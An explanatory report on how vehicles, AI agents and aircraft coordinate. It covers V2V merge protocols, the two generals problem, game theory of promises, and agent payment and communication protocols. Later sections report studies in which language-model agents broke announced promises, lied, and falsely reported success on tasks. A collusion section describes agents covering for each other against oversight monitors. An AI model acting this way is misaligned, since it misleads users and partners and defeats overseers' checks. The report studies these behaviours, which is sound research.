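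## How vehicles announce intentions and agree on maneuvers

The parked car's position report is already false when its unit sends it. A plan is harder to judge, because a car may honestly announce a lane change and drop it a second later. An agreement is harder still, because it depends on what two cars do. Researchers have worked on messages for plans and agreements since about 2015, but most V2V equipment on the road sends only a car's present status.

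### Four classes of cooperation

J3216, SAE International's vocabulary for cooperative driving, divides cooperation into four classes. It has no legal force, but each class implies different duties.

| Class | What the sender does | What the receiver has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | Reports its present state or what its sensors detect | Nothing | A car broadcasts its speed |
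| B: intent-sharing | Reports what it plans to do, and may change the plan | Nothing | A car announces a lane change |
| C: agreement-seeking | Proposes a joint plan | Accept or refuse, and act on a plan it accepts | Two cars arrange a merge |
| D: prescriptive | Gives an instruction within its authority | Comply, in circumstances settled beforehand | Police stop a driverless car |

Class B is intent signalling. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2025), part of an EU-funded glossary, gives the J3216 definition. Under it, receivers don't have to act on a plan that another road user shares, and every road user should drive competently whatever the others do. Class C requires the parties to have the ability and the authority to agree, according to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025). A V2V unit that can only sound a warning has neither, because it can't guarantee that the driver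 will brake.

*Prescriptive cooperation* explains that Class D relies on an earlier understanding that the receiver will follow certain commands, for instance from its own fleet's control center. The receiver does not have to be willing at the time. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) outlines a merge that roadside equipment directs in this way. The European standards body ETSI would leave the car more freedom. In its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), a car checks even an authority's instruction and can reject it.

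### Why most cars send only their status

A human driver can act on a warning based on another car's status, but a car must be able to carry out its part of an agreed maneuver by itself. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023), a paper from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, pointed out that most research assumes every vehicle is automated and connected, while automation in passenger cars was still very limited.

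Every car in a joint maneuver also has to support the protocol, so each extra participant lowers the chance that the maneuver is possible. If a fraction *p* of cars support it, the chance that *k* cars meeting at random can all take part is *p*ᵏ. After five years of V2V in every new car, *p* would be roughly 27%, which gives a chance of about 7.3% for two cars and 2% for three.

Agreements are also harder to check than status reports, because radar can often confirm where another car is, but no sensor can confirm where it will be in four seconds. Carmakers are under little pressure to solve this problem, because automated cars are supposed to be safe without help. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the latest revision of J3216, states that nothing in it should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

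Intent-sharing could spread sooner, because a car can announce its plan without waiting for an answer. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) reports that ETSI recently decided to let Europe's routine status message carry the car's planned path about once a second. Häfner and colleagues proposed intent-sharing as the common minimum for cars whose negotiation protocols differ.

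### A highway merge, step by step

SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), usually called J3186, is the American standard for agreements between cars. It lets implementers decide when a car should cancel an agreement. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) built a complete version with time limits and cancellation. They tested it on lane changes, but ETSI treats a merge of two lanes as the same process as a lane change.

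Suppose a car on a ramp wants to join a highway, and a car in the nearest lane will be beside it when the ramp ends. With the timings from that version, the merge goes as follows:

1. Both cars broadcast their plans at least once a second. The ramp car's software predicts the next five seconds and finds that it can't merge comfortably unless the highway car makes room.
2. The ramp car sends a request every tenth of a second. Under J3186, the request describes each part of the maneuver, including which car performs it, which stretch of road that car will occupy, and when.
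3. The highway car accepts and repeats its response every tenth of a second. If it declines, it simply goes back to broadcasting its own plan. Without an acceptance within one second of the start, the ramp car gives up.
4. The ramp car confirms. The highway car then slows by 7 kilometres an hour over one second and holds the lower speed. Five seconds after it starts to slow, it is 9 metres further back than it would have been.
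5. The ramp car moves over once the gap is large enough. Both cars keep sending messages until the merge is complete. If it still isn't complete three seconds after the planned finish, the agreement expires.
6. If the ramp car no longer wants to merge there, it sends cancellations until the highway car returns to its ordinary broadcasts. The highway car stops making room as soon as it receives one.

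When a maneuver involves more than two cars, J3186 requires all of them to agree, and a single refusal ends the negotiation, according to *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022). Participants can also cancel during the maneuver, for example because of a flat tire. Ambulances and police cars skip the negotiation.

The resulting commitment is weak because either car may drop out without penalty to its owner, although the signed messages can reveal which one did.

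In ETSI's basic design, every car broadcasts the path it plans to drive, and a car that needs help adds the path it would prefer. The design has no separate message for yes or no, so in the merge, the highway car accepts by changing its planned path to stop conflicting with the one the ramp car prefers. This saves messages, but the ramp car could misread a change the highway car made for another reason as an acceptance. ETSI therefore describes explicit replies as an extension.

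Progress on the standards has been slow. J3186 is still in its first edition, from March 2023. ETSI published its study in April 2024, but the standard meant to follow it, TS 103 561, was a draft in January 2025. A year later, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) still called it "ongoing", and there has been no sign of a finished version since.

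### When the last message doesn't arrive

Suppose the highway car accepts, but the ramp car's confirmation never arrives. The ramp car treats the maneuver as agreed, while the highway car can't tell whether its acceptance got through. If the protocol required the highway car to acknowledge the confirmation, that acknowledgement might not arrive either, and then the ramp car couldn't tell whether its confirmation got through.

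Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills, with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only through messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture. No set of rules for exchanging messages can lead to an attack and also guarantee that neither general attacks alone.

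To see why, suppose such rules exist, and take the shortest exchange that ends with both generals attacking. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since the rules guarantee that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the message never reaches him. The exchange would therefore have worked without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. To avoid this contradiction, the generals would have to attack without exchanging any messages, so the messages can't create their agreement.

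The proof rules out certainty, but repetition can make failure very rare. Mizutani, Tsukada and Esaki (2021), in *AutoMCM*, give the arithmetic. If a share *λ* of messages fails to arrive and a car sends *n* copies, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − *λ*ⁿ

A car that repeats a message every tenth of a second sends ten copies in a second. If 20% of messages fail, all ten fail about once in 10 million attempts. If 80% fail, all ten fail about 11% of the time.

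This assumes each copy fails independently, but a truck between the cars could block all ten. A C-V2X reservation conflict could also block them all, because it can last a second and a half, longer than the whole negotiation.

Allowing more time is only a partial answer, because traffic changes while the cars negotiate. Häfner and colleagues recommend allowing less than one second. In Mizutani and colleagues' tests, a one-second limit for each message worked well until about 60% of messages failed.

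Some failures will remain, so the protocol also has to make them harmless. In Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' version, the outcome depends on which messages are missing.

| Messages that never arrive | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | The highway car doesn't know about the plan | The ramp car gives up after one second |
| Responses | The ramp car gets no answer | Both cars give up after one second |
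| Confirmations | The ramp car expects a gap, but the highway car doesn't make one | The ramp car doesn't merge |
| Cancellations | The highway car keeps making room for nothing | It drives slightly slower until the time limit |

Without a confirmation, the highway car returns to ordinary broadcasts, and the ramp car treats the first one it receives as the end of the agreement. If those broadcasts also fail to arrive, the ramp car still has to wait for a real gap, which ETSI would have it confirm with its own sensors.

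This safe default works only if the ramp car has somewhere to wait. In an ordinary lane change, a car can stay in its lane, but a ramp car must keep enough distance to slow down or stop before the ramp ends, even after the other car has agreed to help.

Privacy protection can interrupt an agreement too. If the highway car changes its pseudonym certificate halfway through, its partner may no longer recognize it. ETSI suggests letting cars keep the same identifier until the maneuver is over.

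### What the simulations measured

In a 2025 study, Molina-Masegosa and colleagues tested how much intent-sharing helps with lane changes by simulating a five-kilometre highway with three lanes in each direction. The simulated cars used either a prediction that their neighbors would hold a constant speed or the neighbors' planned movements. Intent-sharing raised the success rate of coordinated lane changes from 57% to 85% at 15 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, and from 41% to 79% at 25 vehicles.

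Most of the gain came from avoiding attempts that would have failed. In the lighter traffic, failures fell from 3.1 to 0.7 per vehicle per hour, while successes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4. The results are close to an upper limit, because the simulated cars had almost perfect knowledge of traffic up to 500 metres ahead. Such knowledge would require nearly every vehicle to share its plan and keep to it.

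The 2026 study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues used a similar highway to test cancellation. Cancellation halved the average time cars spent on agreements that failed. In medium and heavy traffic, it led cars to start 20% to 30% more coordinated lane changes, but successful ones rose by only 5% to 7% at most of those densities. Many of the extra attempts were also canceled. A car canceled when it no longer had a reason to change lanes, and that reason could disappear and return within seconds.

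Mizutani and colleagues ran real driving software for simulated cars on a 260-metre stretch of road in Tokyo. One car needed to change lanes, and another was in the way. When the cars negotiated the change, they arrived 15% sooner at 30 kilometres an hour and 28% sooner at 50 than without negotiation. But the baseline was easy to beat, because without negotiation the car braked hard to a stop after the lane change had begun. Better prediction from sensors might have prevented some of that braking. The computers also exchanged messages over a cable instead of by radio.

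None of the three studies varied the share of cars that could negotiate, so they don't show what a driver would gain during the decades when only some cars could. They show that coordination can help when nearly everyone takes part, but they didn't measure its effect on real crashes.

### Different software and selfish requests

Two cars that send truthful messages can still differ on what counts as safe. ETSI gives the example of a merging car that accepts less than a second of margin before a possible collision, while the car on the highway requires more. The merging car detects no conflict, so it has no reason to ask for help. If such a disagreement persists, ETSI's rule is that both cars fall back on a safe action, usually slowing down.

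Carmakers also have different ways of deciding whether a maneuver is worthwhile. ETSI's extended design lets a car attach a cost to each path, from −1 for the best path it could get with every other car's help to +1 for the greatest effort it would make to help another car. There is no standard formula, so two cars can give the same path different costs.

In one of ETSI's examples, a car approaching a blocked lane gets priority over another because it has much more to gain from help. A selfish manufacturer could program its cars to exaggerate what they would gain, so that they received help more often. Other cars could check whether a lane was blocked, but not how much a delay mattered to the passengers.

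An attacker could do more damage. Monteuuis and colleagues identified 16 possible attacks on a pre-release version of J3186 and rated eight of them high-risk. In one, the attacker negotiates separately with two cars and directs both to the same place at the same time. Each car receives a valid request that looks harmless by itself. A car could reject a single request whose parts overlap, but it could detect this attack only by learning about the other negotiation or noticing the approaching car with its own sensors.

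A car that refuses every request is harder to classify, because it might be attacking the system or just running cautious software. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest looking for repeated refusals within a short time, though heavy traffic could justify all of them.

### Who is at fault when the gap closes

Suppose the highway car opens a gap, then speeds up as the ramp car moves over, and they collide. The ramp car's manufacturer could blame the highway car for breaking the agreement. The highway car's manufacturer could reply that its car had canceled the agreement, or that the ramp car had to give way in any case.

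Signed messages would help settle the dispute, but a signature doesn't prove that the other car received the message. A court would therefore face the same uncertainty that the protocol couldn't remove on the road, and the best evidence of what a car received might be a log that the car's manufacturer controls.

Häfner and colleagues found the law on liability unclear in 2023. The nearest precedent they described was automated parking in Germany, where the operator of the parking system is liable if a car has an accident while the system is directing it. That rule works because one party gives the instructions, which isn't the case when two cars negotiate as equals.

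ETSI assumes that ordinary traffic rules apply when an agreement fails. This default is clear, but it would often leave the merging car responsible for relying on the other car's promise. The highway car gains little by making room, and its manufacturer might have to defend that decision after a crash. Until the law is clearer, refusing is legally safer for the manufacturer.

### How driverless fleets manage without agreements

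Driverless taxis, such as Waymo's, plan their maneuvers without depending on agreements with other companies' cars. They track nearby road users with cameras, radar and lidar, predict what each might do, and choose a path that allows for errors in those predictions. They show their intentions as human drivers do, with turn signals and by the way they move.

A company can share information more easily among its own cars than with other companies' cars, because it controls the software and is responsible for both cars in an exchange. For the same reasons, a single fleet is a natural place to start platooning, in which vehicles drive a few metres apart to save energy.

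When driverless cars from two companies meet at a merge, each has to predict the other's plan, even though both have already computed plans they could send. The main effect is extra caution. ETSI notes that road users who are unsure of each other's plans drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps.

### A lost reply between two agents

AI agents face the two generals problem whenever they book something. Suppose the planning agent orders a train ticket from a vendor's agent, the vendor accepts, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. If the planning agent orders again, its customer may pay twice. If it does nothing, the customer may not know they have a ticket.

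The methods from the road mostly work here too. The planning agent can put its own reference number on the order and use the same number for every attempt, so the vendor recognizes a duplicate. The vendor can hold a seat for ten minutes and release it if no confirmation arrives, much as the highway car stops waiting for a merge. Agents also have more time than cars and can check a booking record after the connection returns.

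But an agent's task doesn't always have a safe default. A car can usually slow down, whereas a planning agent that has canceled the customer's old ticket may be unable to get it back. The agent should therefore wait until the new booking is on record before canceling the old one.

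## Promises between AI agents and what makes them binding

Resending a message can make up for a lost booking reply, but it can't stop a vendor from confirming a seat and then selling it to someone who pays more. Drivers on a collision course both want to avoid the crash, but agents that trade may gain by misleading each other. One agent usually has to pay or deliver first, and then depends on the other to keep its side of the deal.

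### When an announcement is worth believing

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and faces no penalty for acting against it. Whether the receiver should believe it depends on what each side stands to gain.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane. If both pull to their own right or both to their own left, they can pass, and each gets 2 points. Otherwise they block each other and get nothing. One car announces "right". If the other believes it and pulls right, the first car does best by pulling right as well. If it pulled left instead, it would lose its own 2 points, so the announcement is believable.

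Suppose the agents of two delivery companies agree to exchange traffic data. Each company earns $1 from its own data. Checking and sending the data costs the sender $1 and is worth $2 to the receiver. The table lists company A's earnings first.

| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| A withholds | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

If B sends, A earns $3 by withholding and $2 by sending. If B withholds, A earns $1 by withholding and nothing by sending. Withholding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so each earns $1 when both could have earned $2 by sending. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs to test AI agents. Announcing "I will send" doesn't help, because A wants B to believe it whether or not A plans to send, so B learns nothing from it.

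Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey less information as the sender's and receiver's interests move apart. In a 1996 review, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discussed two tests for a message. The first is whether the sender would want to keep its word if the receiver believed the message. The second is whether the sender would want the receiver to believe the message only if it were true. The car's "right" passes both tests, and the delivery company's "I will send" fails both.

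Some games fall in between. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), an experiment with pairs of language-model agents, includes one called the stag hunt. In business terms, two agents earn 5 points each from a joint project. An agent that works alone earns 3 if its partner attempts the joint project and 1 if its partner also works alone. An agent left alone on the joint project earns nothing. An agent that announces "joint project" would keep its word if its partner believed it, because 5 is more than 3. But an agent that planned to work alone would send the same message, because it earns 3 instead of 1 if its partner believes it. The announcement is therefore only weak evidence that the agent will join the project.

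### How a deposit changes the game

Suppose each delivery company gives a neutral party a $2 deposit, which goes to charity if the company's agent doesn't send its data. If B sends, A now earns $1 by withholding and $2 by sending. If B withholds, A loses $1 by withholding and breaks even by sending, so sending is better either way. Any deposit above $1 has this effect, because a company gains only $1 by breaking its promise.

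That assumes the neutral party always detects a breach. If it can prove only a share *q* of breaches, the deposit *D* has to satisfy

*q*·*D* > 1

If the neutral party proves 50% of breaches, the deposit must exceed $2, and if it proves only 10%, the deposit must exceed $10. If it proves 10% but also wrongly penalizes 5% of honest senders, the deposit must exceed $20. An honest company would then expect to lose more than $1 through mistakes, enough to cancel its gain from the exchange. Paying forfeited deposits to the other company would compensate victims but also give each company a reason to allege breaches.

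Both companies have to commit. If only A pays a deposit, B can count on A's data and earn $3 by withholding its own. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that, in general, no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It describes a solution that Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and coauthors proposed in 2010, in which each player's commitment depends on the other's. A promises to send its data only if B makes the same promise. B can then join and earn $2 or stay out and earn $1.

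### Escrow, courts and repeat business

In escrow, a third party collects both sets of data, checks them and releases them together. B can no longer take A's data without supplying its own, so the $3 outcome disappears. If A sends, B earns $2 by sending and $1 by withholding. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a simple announcement can work again. But escrow suits only things a third party can hold and inspect, such as money or files, so it can't secure a promise to keep the data confidential for a year.

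A contract enforceable against the owner covers more kinds of promise and doesn't require anyone to lock up money. Owners can't easily shift the blame to their software. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the injured party still has to identify the owner, and nobody will sue over $2 of traffic data.

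Regular partners may need neither. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *δ* of another, and that each company stops sending for good once the other has failed to send. A company that always sends expects to earn $2/(1 − *δ*) in total. One that withholds now earns $3 once and $1 in every later round, for an expected total of $3 + $*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Always sending earns at least as much when *δ* is at least one half. Strangers who expect to deal only once don't have this protection.

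### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to make promises between strangers binding without a court or a deposit. Each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both delivery companies submit CliqueBot, each earns $2. If one company switches to another program, the other company's CliqueBot withholds its data, and the company that switched earns at most $1. However, one extra space in one company's copy of the code ends the cooperation.

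DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", tolerates such differences. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No program can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. Their argument uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, it can prove cooperation itself. A proof of cooperation does lead to cooperation here, because DupocBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds one.

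These results depend on the assumptions that each side sees the other's real code, that this code determines what happens, that each side can work out what the other's code will do, and that nobody can replace or override the code afterwards.

Predicting what code will do is hard even for ordinary programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analyzing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have made this easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the programs' class names hidden and 84.2% with all names scrambled. However, a real opponent could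 write its code to mislead the reader.

A large AI model is much harder to inspect than these programs. Its behavior comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet use them to prove how the model will act in a negotiation. Its behavior also depends on the owner's instructions, the conversation so far and the available tools. Companies usually keep much of this secret.

Partial information may still help agents cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. But the players were small programs from a known set, which are very different from two companies' language models.

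A more practical approach is to put the promise in a small program outside the model. The program could hold the two deposits and release them under fixed rules. The other company would only need to read that program, and the model could remain unpredictable because it wouldn't control the money.

### What agent protocols can express

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier research on software agents, in which a commitment specifies who owes an action, to whom, under what condition, by when, and what would release the debtor. A business promise usually also needs a remedy for breach.

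If the vendor's route agent makes a complete promise over A2A, the protocol can deliver the message, but its standard task states express little of the promise's meaning.

| Part | Wording | What A2A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "I will return a route" | The task's state reports progress but creates no duty |
| Deadline | "within one minute" | No state for a late task |
| Condition | "once you send a departure time" | The task can pause for missing information |
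| Withdrawal | "you may cancel free of charge before I start" | The client can cancel, but the state doesn't show whether it owes anything |
| Remedy | "or I will pay you $5" | Nothing |

MCP offers less, because a tool call is a request for a result and has no standard place for a promise about the future.

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro examined a related gap by checking five protocols for the features that a group of agents would need to govern itself, including voting, referral to a human and an audit record. They did not test the parts of a promise between two agents, but their distinction between carrying a message and enforcing it applies here. Software that supports A2A can deliver "or I will pay you $5" without recognizing it as a penalty, checking whether it is due or collecting it.

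Neither MCP nor A2A keeps a log that would reveal tampering, so two companies whose agents make a deal could later produce different records of what was agreed. A2A's tracing extension links related messages but doesn't protect the record. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has tamper-evident records. It also lets validators put up money when they check an agent's work, but that money backs the validator's check, not the agent's promise. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol came closest to supporting bargaining, with standard messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer.

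A2A's extensions can define new data and task states, so companies could use them to add all five parts of a promise. An outside party would still have to enforce the promise.

### One purchase with a signed payment authorization

Agents already have a shared format for one narrow part of a deal, the customer's permission to pay. Google has donated this format, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent completes while the customer is away. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates that release to April 28, 2026.

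Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

1. The customer reviews the limits on a screen that AP2 calls the Trusted Surface. They allow two tickets for Saturday's concert at no more than $80 each. The customer agrees and signs an authorization. It is "open", because it sets limits without naming a final order.
2. Tickets go on sale at three in the morning. The agent finds two at $75, and the shop prepares an order for $150.
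3. The agent creates "closed" authorizations for this exact order. One covers the items and goes to the shop, and the other covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.
4. The shop checks that the agent may buy these items. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment details. The shop's payment processor checks that they are authorized for this order.
5. The payment goes through, the shop issues the tickets, and signed receipts complete the record.

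The checks in step 4 would fail if the tickets cost $95, but they would succeed if the agent chose seats behind a pillar, because the customer set no limit on the view. The signatures are good evidence of what the customer allowed, but they can't show that the agent chose well.

The authorization also doesn't oblige the agent to buy anything or the organizer to hold the concert. If the concert is canceled, the customer relies on the shop's terms, the card company's rules and consumer law, all of which existed before AI agents. AP2 works because an item, a price and a payee fit into fixed fields and because payment companies already know how to handle disputes. A promise to find the best route has neither advantage. AP2 could help move a deposit, but someone would still have to decide who had broken the promise.

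### Whether language-model agents keep their word

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-off games for groups of three to five players. The researchers told each model what it had publicly announced and asked what it would actually do. The models chose a different action in 56.6% of scenarios overall, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

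Most of the models' explanations showed no awareness of breaking a promise, perhaps partly because the models hadn't made one. The researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models to maximize their own payoff, so the 56.6% is a poor guide to promises that agents make themselves.

The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), fixed this. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

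One of the games is a five-player prisoner's dilemma in which diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10. If all order the cheap dish, each nets $3, compared with $2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner who alone orders the expensive dish nets $6.80, and the others net $1.80 each. The table shows average payoffs per round. In the mixed groups, the agent whose model differed from the rest announced first.

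| Group | The one different agent | The other agents |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Five Llama | None | $2.99 |
| Five GPT | None | $2.00 |

Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced they would, while GPT and Claude ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though Llama could see what the others had ordered.

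When GPT and Claude played each other, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose, but their payoffs stayed at $2, so honesty alone did not produce cooperation. Agents in the all-Llama group broke their announcements 98.4% of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, yet they earned more than the GPT group.

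No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the six games. Depending on the game, Claude broke 0% to 61.9% of its announcements, GPT 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the models' private plans. Shi and colleagues warn against using these rates as estimates for deployed agents, and developers have since released newer models.

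An agent can also promise something it cannot do. Tang and colleagues tested assistants with 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Some assistants had no tools and would not run again until the user sent another message. When four small open models were not told about these limits, they made an impossible promise or falsely reported success in 45.9% of their replies. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, but that model also judged the replies. Even with a scheduling tool, every model sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

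This failure is easier to prevent than a deliberate breach, because software can compare the promise with the agent's tools before sending the message. Tang and colleagues found that checking replies and rewriting the flagged ones removed more failures than strict instructions did, and the agent refused fewer requests it could have handled.

### What agents gained from binding agreements

Tewolde and colleagues measured how much different arrangements helped AI models cooperate. They tested five models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. A score of 0 means everyone defected, and 1 means everyone cooperated.

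| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of past behavior | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments tied to actions | 0.80 |

The mediator published its rules in advance. It might, for example, cooperate on behalf of everyone who delegated to it if all players delegated, and defect otherwise. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In a further simulation, models that earned more became more common. This competition strengthened cooperation in repeated games and under mediators and contracts, raising the scores for all three to at least 0.99.

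Contracts benefited the models unevenly. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and the researchers described it as sometimes too nice.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements in which one side has to pay first. Two agents crossed a board of colored squares, and each had too few chips of the color the other held. They could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without a contract, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures happened because an agent had run out of chips.

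The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract that software carried out automatically. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61%. When a judge model instead interpreted a plain-language agreement during play, the figure fell to 46%. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but agents with plain-language contracts more often assumed they needed nothing else, so they made half as many further deals.

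When only one agent needed help, contracts raised its average reward by 68% but did not significantly raise the stronger agent's. A company in the stronger position would therefore have little reason to adopt the contract system, much as the first buyers of V2V equipment had little reason to pay for it.

Both studies suggest that agents do better when software enforces their agreements, but the terms were simple and enforcement was free. Neither tested a long dispute, a biased judge or an owner who refuses to pay.

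### Threats and hasty commitments

A tool that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. In the data exchange, B's program could offer to send its data 60% of the time if A always sends, and never to send otherwise. If A accepted, it would earn $1.20 on average and B would earn $2.40. If A refused, it would earn $1. Even very lopsided deals can hold because, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes, programs that read each other can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

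Wyse and colleagues' experiment had a similar result with contracts that divided the points for reaching the goal. An agent could promise at most 20 points, and stronger agents that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured an average of 7.4 points more than they gave.

An owner can instruct an agent to refuse deals below a certain share and make that rule public. In the example, if B held firm, A would lose 20 cents and B would lose $1.40, so B might not try. The law also helps, because courts generally won't enforce promises that someone obtained through unlawful threats. Escrow services could refuse contracts obtained that way too.

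Hasty commitments are a danger when the first to commit gains an advantage. Suppose two delivery agents want the same loading bay. If both are flexible, each earns 3 points. If one insists and the other gives way, the one that insists earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both insist, they block the bay and earn nothing. An agent that binds itself to insist before the other can respond will earn 5, because the other then does best by giving way. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it reads the other's messages, and if both do, neither earns anything. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 as the commitment races problem.

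The simplest safeguard is that no commitment takes effect until both sides have accepted the same text. A short waiting period would also remove much of the advantage of speed. An agent's owner can require a person to approve large or irreversible promises.

A right to withdraw protects agents against mistakes, but if an agent can withdraw at any time without penalty, its promises aren't binding. A reasonable compromise is to let it withdraw for free until the other side has started work or spent money, and then charge it a fee larger than its gain from breaking the promise.

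### Collusion against outsiders

The two delivery companies could also use their deposits to keep prices high. The payoffs could be the same as in the data exchange. Each company would earn more by undercutting the other, and a deposit above $1 would prevent that. Each company would gain $1, but their customers would pay higher prices.

Cooperation between agents can also defeat human oversight. Some safety methods use one AI agent to check another's work or argue against it, and these methods fail if the agents cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of this collusion. They point to reports on 2026 incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

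Penalties can help deter collusion. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which public governance rules reduced collusion between language-model agents from 50% to 5.6%. In real markets, competition authorities would need access to agreements between rivals' agents, and escrow services would need to be required to refuse price-fixing contracts.

Transparency is harder to get right because it helps both honest partners and colluders. Two companies that trade can reasonably let their agents inspect each other's commitment programs. An agent that checks another's work needs to see that work, but the agent being checked should learn as little as possible about its checker.

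## The lessons tested against aircraft, ships and earlier agent languages

In the United States, V2V had little stand-alone value, no government mandate and no agreed radio technology, so we can't tell from its history alone which gap mattered most. Three older attempts to connect machines with different owners had other combinations of strengths and weaknesses. Airliners coordinate emergency maneuvers by radio, ships broadcast their positions, and researchers in the 1990s designed languages for software agents.

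### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II, here TCAS) is a cockpit computer that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. It works independently of air traffic control.

TCAS relies on transponders, radio units that most aircraft already carried so that controllers' radar could identify them. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply, usually with their altitude. TCAS divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 48 seconds. Above 20,000 feet, a voice alert then prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

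If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate:

1. The first computer to detect the threat chooses a direction, such as up.
2. It sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to downward maneuvers, and repeats it every second.
3. The second computer checks for such a message before it chooses, so it picks "descend".
4. If both computers detect the threat at the same moment, both may pick "climb". Every aircraft has a unique address number, and the one with the higher number then reverses its choice.

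This is a much easier problem than a highway merge between two cars because there are only two directions to choose from, both crews want to avoid the collision, and regulators approve the equipment.

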